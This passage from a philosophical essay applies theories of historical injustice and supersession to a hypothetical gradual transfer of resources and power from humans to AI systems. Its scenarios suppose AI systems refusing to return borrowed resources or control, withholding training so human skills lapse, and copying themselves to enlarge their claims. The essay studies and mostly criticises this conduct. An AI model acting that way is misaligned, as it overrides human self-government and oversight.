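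Cohen also worried about people who take no part in a sale. In a passage from his book on Nozick, quoted in *Inequality, Freedom, and Power* (2005), he says one reason to limit people's holdings, however they were acquired, is that large holdings can bring "an unacceptable amount of power over others". The people who didn't go to see Chamberlain still have all their money, but he can now outspend them on anything, including politics.

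For example, suppose 100 people each own one unit of energy and computers, and the government has to listen to humans as long as they hold at least 50 units. Each seller gains 10 from the sale, but everyone loses 30 if the government stops listening. Only the 51st sale takes humans below 50, so almost every seller can correctly say that their own sale made no difference. After 95 sales, each seller is 20 worse off overall, and the five people who never sold are 30 worse off.

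The five owners have been harmed, but not every harm is a wrong. When villagers start driving to a supermarket and the local shop closes, the neighbours who relied on it are worse off, but they had no right to other people's custom. The five have a better complaint because citizens have a claim to take part in deciding how they are governed. Private sales have brought about a change as large as a new constitution, and nobody asked the five about it. They were wronged because there was no public decision, and this gives them a claim to self-government but no title to the 95 units.

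Competition casts doubt on whether the sellers themselves consented, since a firm may hand its decisions to AI to avoid bankruptcy. Nozick held that a lack of options doesn't make a choice involuntary if the people who limited the options acted within their rights. He imagined 26 men and 26 women who all agree on who the most and least desirable partners are. Once the others have paired off, the last man and the last woman can only marry each other or stay single, but nobody has violated their rights. Cohen disagreed about what the example shows. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's summary, he argues that a person can be forced to do something and still do it freely, as when a worker accepts the only job available.

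An English court faced a choice of this kind in 1903. A tug's master had offered a ship in danger "£1,000 or no rope", and the ship's master had agreed. The court refused to enforce that price and awarded £200 instead, so the ship's owners still had to pay for the rescue, but on better terms. People who sold their units under heavy competitive pressure might similarly have a good claim to a higher price and a weaker claim to get the units back. The sellers in history A have real alternatives only by assumption, and actual sellers might not have them.

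People born in year 30 agreed to nothing. This hardly matters for property, since children can't reclaim a house that their parents sold before they were born. Authority is different, because parents don't own their children's future votes and so can't sell them. Nozick dismissed arguments that people accept an arrangement by living under it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* quotes his remark that "tacit consent isn't worth the paper it's not written on". That these generations never consented doesn't settle what they could claim as redress.

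Even people who agreed may have been unable to give everything away. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that the law should not uphold a contract in which a man sells himself into slavery. Mill reasoned that we respect a man's choices for the sake of his freedom, which this choice would end, so he denied that anyone could be "free not to be free". Nozick disagreed and thought a free system would allow such a sale. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he regarded enslaving someone for life without consent as a wrong that no compensation could make good.

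If Mill's reasoning extends to a whole people, an electorate may leave a task to AI systems for as long as it likes, but it has no right to permanently give up the power to take the task back. Countries transfer powers by treaty, but a treaty can allow withdrawal, and the United Kingdom used such a provision to leave the European Union in 2020.

Mill's argument would change what people are owed in history A. The sales of units would stand, but people could still take back control over collective decisions, just as they could take back the 50 borrowed units in history B. If humans asked for that control in year 40 and the AI systems refused, the refusal would be an initial injustice, even though nobody had done anything wrong until then. Barnett's supporters could object that self-government differs from personal liberty, since democracies already subject people to decisions they voted against.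 But voters who lose an election can try again at the next one.

### Injustice without a culprit

Restitution requires a wrongful act and usually a wrongdoer. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young thought some serious injustices have neither. Her example in *Responsibility for Justice* (2011) is Sandy, a single mother who has to leave her flat because a developer has bought the building. Sandy works in a distant suburb and spends her savings on a car to get there. She finds a flat she can barely afford, but the landlord wants three months' rent in advance, which she no longer has, and she may become homeless. The developer, the landlord and the letting agent all follow the rules, and some of them are kind to her.

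Young calls it structural injustice when ordinary social processes expose large groups of people to domination or deprivation while giving others more power or opportunity. She thinks everyone who takes part in these processes, including the victims, shares a responsibility to change them, though she doesn't think they are all to blame.

Gradual disempowerment fits Young's description closely. A manager who automates a department and a customer who prefers the cheaper product are both acting normally. Material comfort would not remove the injustice, because Young counts exposure to domination as well as deprivation. History A can therefore contain a structural injustice in year 40 even if every sale was fair. But nobody wrongfully took Sandy's flat, so she is owed a housing system that doesn't leave people in her position, rather than the flat itself. Humans in history A would likewise have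 a claim to different institutions, but not to the return of the 95 units.

Catherine Lu, a political theorist at McGill University, applies the structural approach to colonialism in *Justice and Reconciliation in World Politics* (2017). She wants reformers to focus on unjust structures that persist. Where a historical injustice no longer causes structural disadvantage, she sees no special need for reparations between generations, except perhaps to reduce distrust. Since the three histories end with the same distribution, her approach would treat them much more alike than Nozick's would. This helps people who can't prove how the units changed hands, but is less helpful to the lenders in history B, who may want their 50 units back even if nobody dominates them any longer.

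A claim about present structures doesn't depend on an old entitlement, so the usual reasons for thinking entitlements fade don't apply to it. It ends when the structure stops being unjust, which may take more than a change in material conditions. The philosopher Seunghyun Song, writing about languages that dominant groups have pushed aside, argues that considerations of dignity make such injustices hard to supersede.

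Jeff Spinner-Halev, another political theorist, writes in *Enduring Injustice* (2012) about historical wrongs that are still going on. He argues that the important fact about them is that they persist and seem likely to continue, not that they began long ago. The historian Patrick Wolfe made a related point about settler colonialism in 2006 when he called invasion "a structure not an event". In history C, the rules that shut people out in year 1 shut them out again in year 40. The exclusion hasn't ended, so it would be premature to ask whether justice still requires a remedy for it as a past wrong.

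Waldron has an answer to part of this. His thesis is about whether a continuing deprivation is still unjust, so pointing out that it continues doesn't refute him. F goes on drinking G's water after the drought begins, and by then F has a right to. But F's thirst would not entitle it to exclude G from the meeting on how to ration the water. Similarly, a change in needs might make it just for AI systems to keep many of the 95 units in history C, but it would not follow that they may go on excluding people from making the rules.

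### The dispute of November 2026

People in the AI industry are already arguing about what humans should hand over to AI. Citing unnamed people familiar with internal discussions, Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Axios, 25 November) that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. The article also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that in life-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI. He had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

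Executives at other AI companies had been objecting to the idea without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Mills that it is extremely common in AI safety circles to expect a handover, though not everyone who expects one welcomes it.

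Amodei replied the same day. Castro (2026) reported for Newsweek, in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, that he called it "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up self-determination. He accused Axios of blurring the difference between letting AI govern society and letting it complete a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report. Mills (2026), in a follow-up titled *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, quoted his complaint that rival executives repeat slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products".

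Amodei's distinction would respect Mill's limit if governing and completing tasks stayed separate. But in the process Kulveit and colleagues describe, people hand over tasks such as approving a loan or drafting a regulation, and enough of these together amount to governing, though nobody ever hands over the government itself. The executives Castro quotes all reject a general handover, which leaves the harder question of which tasks people should keep. Amodei himself says the real debate is about where to draw such boundaries.

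Public objections of this kind could matter later, much as an owner's protests matter in a dispute over adverse possession, because they make it harder to argue that humanity didn't mind losing its influence. But a few executives can't give or refuse consent for everyone else. Castro cites some evidence of wider resistance, a Reuters/Ipsos survey from earlier in 2026 in which 57 per cent of Americans opposed the construction of a data centre in their community. However, 77 per cent worried that data centres would raise electricity costs, so many opponents may have been thinking about their bills rather than about who controls the computers.

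## Which later changes would weaken humanity's claim to resources?

By year 40 the AI systems could concede that they broke the loan agreement in history B, or that the rules in history C were unfair, and still argue that they may keep what they hold. They would have to point to something that has changed since. They might now need the units to survive or have grown attached to them, or so many people might have planned their lives around the arrangement that undoing it would be wrong.

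### Whose needs count

G had to share its waterhole because F's people would otherwise have died of thirst. It is less clear that anyone suffers when a data centre loses power. A steelworks needs coal but has no claim to it for its own sake, and if it closes, the concern is for its workers and customers. The needs of AI systems can therefore weaken humanity's claim only if the systems have interests that matter for their own sake, or if people depend on their work.

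A being has moral status if its interests matter for its own sake. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively suggest that AI systems could have it. Like Barnett, they don't think moral status should depend on what a mind is made of. They propose that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, however they came into existence. This principle doesn't identify which systems have experiences, and Bostrom and Shulman find it unclear whether present or near-term systems are conscious to any degree.

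Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that, on some accounts, a system that pursues goals could matter morally even without consciousness. But goals are a poor guide to needs, because engineers can choose them. One of their examples is a preference that at least fourteen stars exist, and a mind that wanted only this would need very little from anybody. An engineer could equally build a mind that wanted every processor on Earth. Wanting vast resources can't be enough to create a claim to them, so a need should mean what a mind requires to go on living reasonably well.

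If the AI systems in year 40 have no moral status and nobody depends on them, their needs don't count, and humans could reclaim all 50 units in history B and all 95 in history C. More probably, nobody will be sure whether the systems have moral status. People could then save a complete copy of every mind before switching anything off, and restart the minds if they later decided that switching them off was a mistake. Bostrom and Shulman recommend something similar for early AI systems, so that people can put safety first now and treat the systems fairly later.

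People's dependence on AI systems is easier to establish. Suppose AI systems use 20 of their units of resources to run hospitals, water treatment and food deliveries. Cutting off those units would kill people, including some who share in the claim to get them back. But humans could take over the 20 units on condition that they kept the same services going, just as a hospital can change owners without closing a ward. People's dependence would then restrict how the new owners used the units without determining who owned them.

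If humans had forgotten how to run the services and the AI systems declined to work for them, people would have to relearn the work before they took over. This would delay restitution without ending the claim. The systems might be entitled to decline, since Bostrom and Shulman think nobody should make an AI work without its informed consent if it can give it.

### The calculation for year 40

In the next case, the AI systems do have moral status and all needs count equally. They need 60 of their 95 units, which leaves 35 to spare. Humans hold 5 units and need 15, perhaps because land and power have become so expensive that 5 units no longer support everyone.

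In history A, humans sold their units fairly, so they have no claim to restitution. But they are 10 units short, and the AI systems could give up 10 without going short themselves. G had to share in the drought even though it had acquired its waterhole fairly. By the same reasoning, the AI systems must transfer 10 units, and would have to even if humans had never owned any.

In history B, humans have a claim to the 50 units they lent. Returning all 50 would leave the AI systems with the 45 units they bought, which is 15 fewer than they need. They can therefore return only 35, and their need supersedes the claim to the other 15.

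History C gives humans a claim to all 95 units. The AI systems bought none of them, but they need 60 to live on. That need supersedes the human claim to those 60, and the AI systems can return the other 35.

| History | Basis of the claim | Units claimed | Units to hand over | Units superseded | Human and AI holdings afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Present need | 10 | 10 | 0 | 15 and 85 |
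| B | Unreturned loan | 50 | 35 | 15 | 40 and 60 |
| C | Wrongful taking | 95 | 35 | 60 | 40 and 60 |

In histories B and C, need ends only part of humanity's claim. This is partial supersession, and Waldron has since accepted that supersession is a matter of degree. His waterhole example makes partial supersession easy to overlook, because the last waterhole has little water to spare once everyone has drunk. In year 40, humans and AI minds together need 75 units, which leaves 25 that nobody needs. The AI systems keep those 25 in history A because they bought them, but in histories B and C the 25 go to humans, because need was the AI systems' only reason for keeping what they wrongly held.

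Histories B and C end with the same division, even though the wrong in C was much larger. They differ in the superseded part, which is four times as large in C, and the AI systems may still owe compensation for it.

The result also depends on measuring justice by need. If justice required everyone to share all 100 units in proportion to need, humans would get 20 and AI minds 80 in all three histories, regardless of who had bought, borrowed or taken what. Theories of justice that more fully determine present shares leave less room for old claims.

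In 1992, however, Waldron wrote that his thesis applies only if people are making an honest attempt to arrange things justly for the future. AI systems that kept 35 spare units while humans went short would fail this test. They couldn't refuse to return the loan by appealing to a scheme of fair shares that they weren't following themselves.

Proposals for sharing the world with AI minds often give humans less than histories B and C would. Shulman and Bostrom compare giving all resources to humans with giving 99.99 per cent to what they call super-beneficiaries, minds that get far more well-being out of resources than humans can. They think humans might find the remaining 0.01 per cent at least nine-tenths as good as having everything, because AI would make the world so rich. In their 2023 paper, they write that a plausible case could be made for certain minimums, including that existing humanity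 should control a significant fraction of accessible resources, such as 10 per cent.

If 0.01 per cent would be enough to live well on, human need would almost never justify a large transfer. People who wanted 35 units back would have to base their claim on the loan or the taking. Growing wealth would therefore make history more important to humanity's claim, unless the needs of AI minds grew as well.

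### A right to use the units or a right to own them

Even where need defeats a claim to restitution, it may give the needy party only the right to use a thing, as with the hiker in the cabin. Ownership is a bundle of rights to use a thing, earn income from it, decide who else may use it and sell it. In history B, AI minds need to run on 15 of the borrowed units, but they don't need to sell or rent out those units. Humans could hold title to the units, let the minds keep using them and charge whatever rent the minds could pay while still meeting their needs.

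Who holds the title would matter if the AI systems' needs fell. Suppose better chips let the same AI minds live equally well on 40 units. In history B, the 45 units they bought would then cover all their needs, and they could return the remaining 15. In history C, they could return 55 units instead of 35. Humans benefit from these improvements if supersession lasts only as long as the need, but if the AI systems had become full owners in year 40, they could keep the units they saved and owe nothing for them.

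The first description seems more accurate. The AI minds' need was the only reason for letting them keep the 15 units, so it is hard to see why they should keep the units once that need is gone. Waldron's harder waterhole case also supports this description.

### Needs that a holder can copy

The needs of AI minds could also grow, and much faster than human needs. New Zealand's population took about 160 years to grow twentyfold. A population of AI minds that doubled every month would grow that much in less than five months, if it had the hardware. Shulman and Bostrom note that software is easy to copy exactly, so population changes that would take humans centuries could happen within a fraction of a human lifetime. They add that a deleted mind can be replaced immediately, whereas humans need nine months to produce a baby.

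Each of these minds might also need little energy. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy one person uses in a month could keep ten digital minds going for a year. At that rate, if 15 units support 10 billion people, 60 units would support 4.8 trillion digital minds. If all 100 units were shared equally among these humans and digital minds, the whole human population would get about a fifth of one unit. Shulman and Bostrom also point out that if digital minds had an equal claim to a universal basic income, the minds could multiply until an equal payment was too small to keep a human alive.

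If each AI mind needs few resources to live, humanity benefits when the number of minds is fixed, because the AI systems can return more, but is harmed when the number can grow. If AI minds multiplied until they needed 120 units, total need would be 135, and dividing 100 units in proportion to need would give humans about 11, fewer than the 15 they need. Once AI minds needed more than 285 units, humans would have to give up part of the 5 they already held. The hardware limits how many minds can run at once, but paused minds that had already lived for a while might reasonably claim a turn to run.

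*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Shulman and Bostrom conflate two ways in which digital minds might outweigh humans. They define a super-beneficiary as an individual that gains more from resources than any human could, but their first reason for expecting super-beneficiaries is that digital minds could outnumber humans. The distinction matters in year 40 because some people think that many small claims can never add up to outweigh one person's claim to stay alive. If they are right, a trillion minds that each wanted a little extra electricity would not be justified in taking a human's last meal. But this view would do little to protect the human if each of those minds would die without the electricity.

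The copies resemble the children stranded at G's waterhole. They didn't break the loan agreement or write the rules, and they exist now, regardless of what anyone should have done earlier. If the children's thirst counts, it is hard to deny that the copies' need for power does too.

The children, however, couldn't survive the trek west, whereas people could move a digital mind to another data centre in moments if it agreed. The mind can also wait in storage until next year, while a child can't put off drinking that long. It is unclear whether an exact copy is a new person or the same person running twice. Shulman and Bostrom leave this open, although copies that then have different experiences would soon be as distinct as twins.

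Digital minds can also run more slowly. Suppose the AI minds needed exactly the 45 units they had bought in year 20, and after the refusal somebody made copies that needed 15 more. Every superseded unit in history B would then be due to copying done after the wrong. If the computing a mind needs is proportional to its speed, all the minds could run at three-quarters speed on 45 units, and humans could have their 50 units back without anyone being switched off.

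Slowing down would deprive the minds of a quarter of the time they would otherwise have experienced by any given date, and Shulman and Bostrom think experienced time is the right measure of how much a longer life is worth. But a mind with no fixed lifespan can make up the time later, unlike a child who dies of thirst. Running at full speed in the meantime seems more like a benefit than a need, at least when somebody else owns the machines.

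The parties that made the copies should provide most of their support. Shulman and Bostrom ask what would happen if people could have a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a biochemical reactor. They expect that societies would restrict this, perhaps by issuing permits or by making parents post a bond large enough to support each child. The same rule would be fair for digital minds. An AI system that makes copies should support them out of its own units, with human units used only as a last resort. But if it made the copies without posting a bond and has nothing left, they would still need power. An AI system would also have a reason to make dependants on purpose if human units would then support them.

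### Can AI systems be attached to what they hold?

Attachment might protect holdings that the AI systems don't need. Waldron's argument from attachment draws on the American legal scholar Margaret Jane Radin. Her *Property and Personhood* (1982) distinguishes personal property, which is part of how its owner lives and understands herself, from fungible property, which the owner keeps only for what it can do or buy. Her test is whether a replacement would make up for the loss. Insurance money will make up for a wedding ring stolen from a jeweller, but even an identical ring won't make up for one stolen from the person who wears it. Similarly, a block of flats is fungible to a commercial landlord but may be personal to its residents.

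By this test, almost all of the 95 units are fungible, because one unit of energy and computing capacity does the same work as another. An AI system that had to exchange a data centre in Nevada for an equally good one in Norway would lose little.

The machines that run a mind are a harder case, because they look more like its body than its property. For Radin, artificial body parts are fungible when a hospital buys them but not once a surgeon implants them in a patient. An AI mind that couldn't exist on any other machine would have a claim to that machine similar to the patient's claim to the implant. But Bostrom and Shulman think that a mind could survive a move between computers. It couldn't replace its memories, and Radin counts diaries and family albums as personal property because memory helps make someone the same person over time. An AI mind would therefore have a strong claim to keep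 its own records but a weak claim to keep particular machines.

The best case for an AI system's attachment rests on another view Radin describes, that persons' plans for the future help make them who they are. An AI system that had spent twenty years building a research programme around one site might lose something that an equivalent site elsewhere wouldn't replace. That could justify letting it keep the site and return a different one, but not letting it keep all 50 borrowed units.

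Radin doesn't think every strong bond deserves protection. She excludes bonds that most people would agree are unhealthy, such as a fetishist's bond with a shoe, or that of a caricatured capitalist who can express her nature only by controlling vast quantities of things and other people. An AI system that felt incomplete without 95 per cent of the world's energy and computers would fall into the same category. But Radin relies on a consensus about what is healthy, and by year 40 somebody would have to decide whether to include AI minds in that consensus.

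Developers might also design an AI system to feel attached to its holdings. Waldron thinks that deliberate efforts to keep an attachment alive don't make it less significant, but he was writing about refugees who had lived in the place they missed, or whose parents had. If an attachment that engineers installed counted just as much, a software update could cause a change that he expected to take generations.

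Even a sincere attachment may have grown out of wrongdoing. *Atrocity, Entitlement, and Personhood*, an article in the Virginia Law Review, challenges Radin by arguing that claims based on attachment often arise from violence and other harm people did while acquiring and owning property. A planter's family could love a plantation that slaves had built. In history B, any attachment to the 50 units that began after year 20 developed while the AI systems were refusing to return them. It should still count for something, especially if the minds that feel it came into existence later, but it would be a poor reason to refuse the lender.

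### Do remembering and demanding keep a human attachment alive?

By year 40 most people under 50 would have no adult memory of humans running the power supply. They might learn about it at school, resent the loss of control and march every year to regain it. Waldron would not think this enough, since he says of Palestinian refugees that strenuous demands must be supported by something in their present attachment to the land.

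His point has less force against the human claim in history B, because that claim depends on a promise, not on attachment to the 50 units. If AI systems can't claim much attachment to fungible things, humans don't need to prove that they are attached to them.

Some losses would be more personal, such as a village cleared for a data centre or a farm that one family had worked for a century. Whether people's attachment to such places fades depends on what they keep doing. Former villagers who tend the graves, hold their weddings nearby and teach their children the names of the fields still have a life connected with the place. If their grandchildren only sign a petition once a year, that is much weaker evidence of attachment, although it may be all they can do if a fence keeps them out.

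Demands also put the holder on notice, an effect that Waldron's discussion of attachment leaves out. An AI system that receives a formal demand for the 50 units every year can't claim that it innocently assumed it would keep them, and neither can a company that buys them knowing about the dispute. So even if demands can't preserve a human attachment to the units, they can prevent the holder from forming a reasonable expectation of keeping them.

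### What the holders could expect

Jeremy Bentham thought property consisted of expectation. Radin also wants to protect some expectations, but for a narrower reason. She thinks people's plans for the future are part of what makes them persons, so the law should protect their expectation of keeping the things those plans are built around. An AI-run company's expectation of next year's rent from a data centre would count on Bentham's view but not on Radin's, because the company could earn the same income from something else.

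Bentham traced such expectations to the law, so his view treats histories B and C differently. In history B, the loan was legally due to end in year 20, so the AI systems had no lawful basis for planning beyond that date. In history C, the rules backed the AI systems from the beginning. By Bentham's standard, the systems that took 95 units in history C therefore have a better-founded expectation than the systems that kept 50 in history B. That is hard to accept, particularly if AI systems or their owners helped write the rules.

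The philosopher Daniel Loewe (2024), in *Compensation and Overcoming of Historical Injustice*, extends the argument from expectation. He argues that Waldron gives too little attention to legitimate expectations, which would strengthen Waldron's thesis. He thinks that when a state has encouraged its citizens for generations to rely on their holdings, nobody can disregard those expectations in correcting a historical injustice. Truccone (2024), in *Legacies of Historical Injustice*, the introduction to the journal issue containing Loewe's article, summarises him as holding that present citizens' expectations should take precedence over historical claims to territory. That is a stronger claim, because a state could take expectations into account by giving notice, paying for losses or letting people stay in their homes, and still return the land.

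A legitimate expectation also has to be more than a legal one. *Legitimate Expectations in Theory, Practice, and Punishment (2017)* considers the view, common in theories of justice since John Rawls, that people are entitled to whatever the public rules of their society promise them. The paper objects that this holds only if the rules belong to a fully just scheme, which probably no actual society has. Read strictly, the objection would leave nobody with a legitimate expectation of anything, and a retired nurse would have no better claim to her pension than a thief has to what he stole. More plausibly, an expectation carries less weight the less fair the rules behind it are. The rules in history C shut out the people who lost by them, so expectations based on those rules should carry little weight.

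Loewe is also writing about citizens, and AI systems may not even be legal persons. Idaho and Utah, for instance, have passed what Liebman (2026) calls nonpersonhood statutes, which deny legal personhood to AI systems, animals and natural features. An AI system under such a law could hardly say that the state had encouraged it to expect to keep its property, since the law doesn't let it own any. Its needs might still count, because moral status doesn't depend on legislation. But the lawful expectations would mostly belong to the companies that held title to the property, and to the people who relied on those companies.

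### People who rely on the new order

Many of those people would be human. By year 40, someone might have a pension invested in shares of AI-run companies, a mortgage from an AI-run bank and a job that is useful only because AI systems do the rest of the work. She would also belong to the group with a claim to the units, so restitution could give her a share of the returned capacity but take away her pension.

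For example, suppose that in history B the income from 20 of the 35 spare units pays the pensions of 20 people in a community of 100, with each pensioner receiving the income from one unit. If the AI systems return those units and the community shares the income equally, everyone gets a fifth of a unit's income. The 80 others gain a fifth each and the pensioners lose four-fifths each. The community gains control of the units, but humanity's income from them stays the same, and the immediate financial effect is to move money from the pensioners to their neighbours.

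New Zealand has a milder version of this overlap. Maori also live in its cities and depend on its economy, but many of the people who would lose by giving the land back are not Maori. If AI systems had run almost everything for decades, nearly every human might rely on them for something. The pensioners could also answer the charge of profiting from a wrong better than the AI systems could, since they probably had no part in refusing to return the loan and may have had no other way to save for old age.

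Their reliance is a good reason to protect them, but a weak reason to leave the units where they are. *Justifying compensation for frustrated legitimate expectations* discusses a rule of European administrative law under which public bodies can be liable for damages if they lead people to expect something and then disappoint them. A rule like this compensates people who relied on the old arrangement while still letting the authority change its policy. The community could take back the 20 units and use the income to keep paying existing pensions until the pensioners died. Younger people would have time to make other plans. The AI systems could reasonably bear part of the cost, since they kept the units for twenty years after the loan ended.

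The claim could also end if everyone who shared in it freely agreed to let the AI systems keep the units. This would be a waiver rather than supersession, because people would be giving up a right they still had. A majority probably could not waive the claim for everyone else. If the pensioners gave up their own shares of the 50 units, their neighbours would still be entitled to theirs.

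## Would a claim to self-government fade as well?

In year 40 the AI systems might be entitled to keep the 60 units they need, but that wouldn't entitle them to make the laws humans live under. The changes that weaken a claim to property may not weaken a claim to self-government in the same way, or at all.

### Why ruling differs from owning

If F drinks a litre of G's water, G can't drink it too, but a new voter doesn't use up anyone else's vote. Each person's influence shrinks as an electorate grows, but ten million citizens can be as equal to one another as ten thousand. So a drought can force G to give up some of its water, but no shortage makes it necessary to deprive G of an equal part in government.

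Need is also a weaker justification here, because F can drink without governing G. AI minds that need 60 units likewise need a secure supply, and a law that humans helped to make could guarantee it. They could argue that the supply will never be safe while humans have any power to cut it off. Rulers who suspend elections in an emergency make a similar argument, but even when they are right, the justification ends with the emergency.

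Philosophers who write about territory make a similar distinction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Territorial Rights and Territorial Justice*, the central territorial right is jurisdiction, the right to make and enforce laws in a place. Someone who buys a farm in France may rent it out or sell it, but French law still applies there. The political theorist Anna Stilz, in *Territory and Self-Determination*, distinguishes a group's claim to live somewhere and form political institutions there from a state's right to govern the place and its people. AI minds that could not run anywhere else might have a claim to stay and to take part in forming institutions, but they would still have to show what entitled them to govern humans.

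Need does sometimes support a claim to self-government. In a 2008 article, the philosopher Cara Nine extended the debate about supersession from property to territorial rights. Two years later, she argued that if rising seas leave island states without any land, other states might have to give up some territory so that the islanders could govern themselves again. A population of AI minds might ask for a similar domain. But the islanders would have no authority over the citizens of the state that gave up the land, and AI minds could likewise expect to govern only themselves.

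### Waldron on governments that can't do the job

In "Supersession and Sovereignty", a 2006 lecture that he posted as a paper in 2013, Waldron argues that sovereignty can be superseded too. Suppose a colonial regime unjustly took power from an indigenous people in the nineteenth century. Since then, people have come to expect a modern state to do many things that no government did at the time, such as running hospitals and paying pensions. Waldron opposes returning sovereignty to groups or regimes that couldn't perform these functions. Unlike the waterhole case, where only the weather changed, this case also involves a change in the standard for judging a government.

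There is a clear case for applying this to AI. By year 40, AI systems might run the power grid, hospitals and food supply with software that no human understands. An engineer who was 25 in year 0 would be 65, and might have spent half her career without touching a control panel. Waldron's reasoning suggests that power shouldn't revert to a human government that would fail to keep the power on, even if the AI systems had gained control wrongfully. The gap could also widen much faster than it did in New Zealand if AI systems kept raising the level of service that people expected.

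But a government doesn't have to perform every function itself. Ministers of health don't operate on patients, and a town council that knows nothing about sewers can hire engineers. Most of the gap would disappear if AI systems followed an elected human government's instructions, and if they refused, their refusal would be the main obstacle to human government.

The council does need some way to tell whether the engineers have done what it asked. It can hire different engineers to check, or look at the river. A human government whose inspectors were all AI systems might have to trust the systems it was supposed to govern. People who wanted to govern would therefore need enough skill to check the work, though much less than they would need to do all of it.

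A written promise to return power might also lose its force. In a 2006 article on the Treaty of Waitangi, Waldron argued that circumstances can supersede treaties, including treaties with indigenous peoples that assumed a different division of governing responsibilities. One of his examples is the capitulations, agreements under which the Ottoman Empire gave Europeans privileges such as exemption from certain taxes. Critics came to see them as unequal and incompatible with modern ideas of sovereignty.

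Suppose that in history B humans had also lent the AI systems authority over the courts until year 20. The AI systems might argue that the promise to return it was obsolete, because courts now did work that nobody had imagined when the loan began. The capitulations would be a poor precedent for that argument, because they gave privileges to powerful outsiders, and the people who objected to them wanted to govern their own territory. An agreement in year 40 that exempted AI systems from human law would resemble them more closely.

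### If the gap didn't justify the taking

Waldron denies that a gap in competence would have justified the colonial takeover. John Stuart Mill, who spent most of his working life at the East India Company, disagreed. He wrote in *On Liberty* that despotism was a legitimate way to govern "barbarians" if it aimed at their improvement. Meyer and Waligore ask how Waldron can reject a gap in competence as a reason for taking power and still use one today as a reason against returning it.

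He could answer that people have come to rely on the new services. Nobody's life depended on the hospital when the settlers arrived, because it didn't exist yet, but patients would die if it closed now. The loss of services that keep people alive is a good reason not to replace a government overnight, even though the hope of better services is a poor reason to depose one.

This answer has some force, but it supports setting a timetable for returning self-government more than refusing to return it. In December 1960 the United Nations General Assembly declared that a lack of political, economic, social or educational preparedness should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence. Belgium had left the Congo less than six months earlier. The country had at most a few dozen university graduates and no Congolese army officers, and the army mutinied within a week of independence. The Congo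 shows that competence matters. But Belgium had run the schools and chosen the officers, so it could hardly have cited the shortage of graduates and Congolese officers as a reason to stay.

The AI systems in history B would be in a similar position. Suppose humans still knew how to run the 50 borrowed units in year 20, but the refusal then kept them out of the control rooms for twenty years and their skills lapsed. If the AI systems could rely on this lack of practice, they would have a reason to stop teaching people anything useful.

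Waldron does allow the results of an injustice to supersede it, as they do for the invaders' infant children at G's waterhole. In year 40, the patients who would die in a blackout are in the children's position. Their need can delay a handover of control, just as it can delay the return of property, but who governs the grid makes no difference to them. If people needed ten years to learn to supervise it, the AI systems should start teaching them in year 40 and hand over control in year 50. They couldn't refuse to teach and then object that nobody was ready.

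Some of the gap would have opened even if no one had done anything wrong. The power grid of year 40 might be too complicated for humans to run, even if they had never stopped practicing. People might then prefer a simpler grid that wasted some power but which they could supervise. That choice would be reasonable, even though a competent government in Waldron's sense might not make it.

### Who decides what a government is for

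The preference for a simpler grid conflicts with the expectations in Waldron's argument, and Meyer and Waligore ask whose expectations those are. If indigenous peoples had no free and equal part in forming those expectations, the modern state's functions may be only the latest development of settler colonialism. Indigenous peoples might also have their own, possibly better, ideas about what self-determination requires.

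The philosopher Esme Murdock develops this objection in a 2022 article in the collection that Meyer and Waligore introduce. She argues that Waldron treats the existing settler state's functions as the right ones, and treats a continuing injustice as part of a past that can't be recovered. She thinks many American institutions don't work for Indigenous and Black people because they grew out of institutions that existed to oppress those groups. One of her examples is the police, which she traces back to slave patrols.

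Meyer and Waligore report that Waldron accepts much of this. He agrees that settler injustice, and the distrust it causes, may keep the present regime from functioning adequately. But he says this bears on whether supersession has happened in a particular country and is no objection to the thesis itself. He is right as a matter of logic, but his reply makes the argument from competence much harder to use, because anyone who relies on it must show that the regime works for the people it took power from. If answering to voters is one purpose of government, an AI-run state that ended hunger but ignored every election would fail badly.

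Christie's complaint that settler society alone chooses the test also covers indigenous systems of law and authority. He argues that a supersession theorist can call these systems "no longer viable and/or valid" only by settlers' standards. His example is the land title that Canadian courts have recognised since 1997. The courts defined this title themselves, and Canadian legislatures may still infringe it if they can justify doing so. He thinks this turns indigenous communities into stakeholders, whose interests the state weighs before making the final decision. A people can evidently win a property right without gaining authority over its land.

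Waldron concedes that indigenous understandings of the link between land and people should complement the "analytic thinness" of his account. Adding them would improve the account but wouldn't change who applies it. Christie accepts that supersession arguments might be useful where all parties share an outlook on law and justice. AI systems that learned from human writing might share more of humanity's outlook than British settlers shared with the peoples of the Pacific coast. But if AI systems ran the courts in year 40, they would be deciding whether humans were fit to replace them, and a shared outlook wouldn't make them impartial.

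Douglas Sanderson, a member of the Opaskwayak Cree Nation, argues in *Against Supersession* (2011) against treating the wrongs as historical, because they are also contemporary wrongs against living people. He doesn't deny that circumstances have changed, but he thinks this only means that people have to deal with the injustice under present conditions. He expects this to involve difficult choices and probably some sacrifice.

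His point seems stronger for government than for property, because a regime that excludes people makes new decisions without them every year. In history C, people born after the first rules came in could object to a law that AI systems passed in year 40 without having to prove anything about year 1.

Sanderson also gives reasons to doubt that older governments lacked the functions their people needed. The Gitksan and Witsuwit'en of British Columbia had exact boundaries, formal rules about trespass and a kind of licensing system through which clans shared land and labour. According to their oral history, the Iroquois nations founded their League to end wars among themselves. None of this is a pension system, but these governments did difficult things their members expected of them.

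### Locke on the descendants of the conquered

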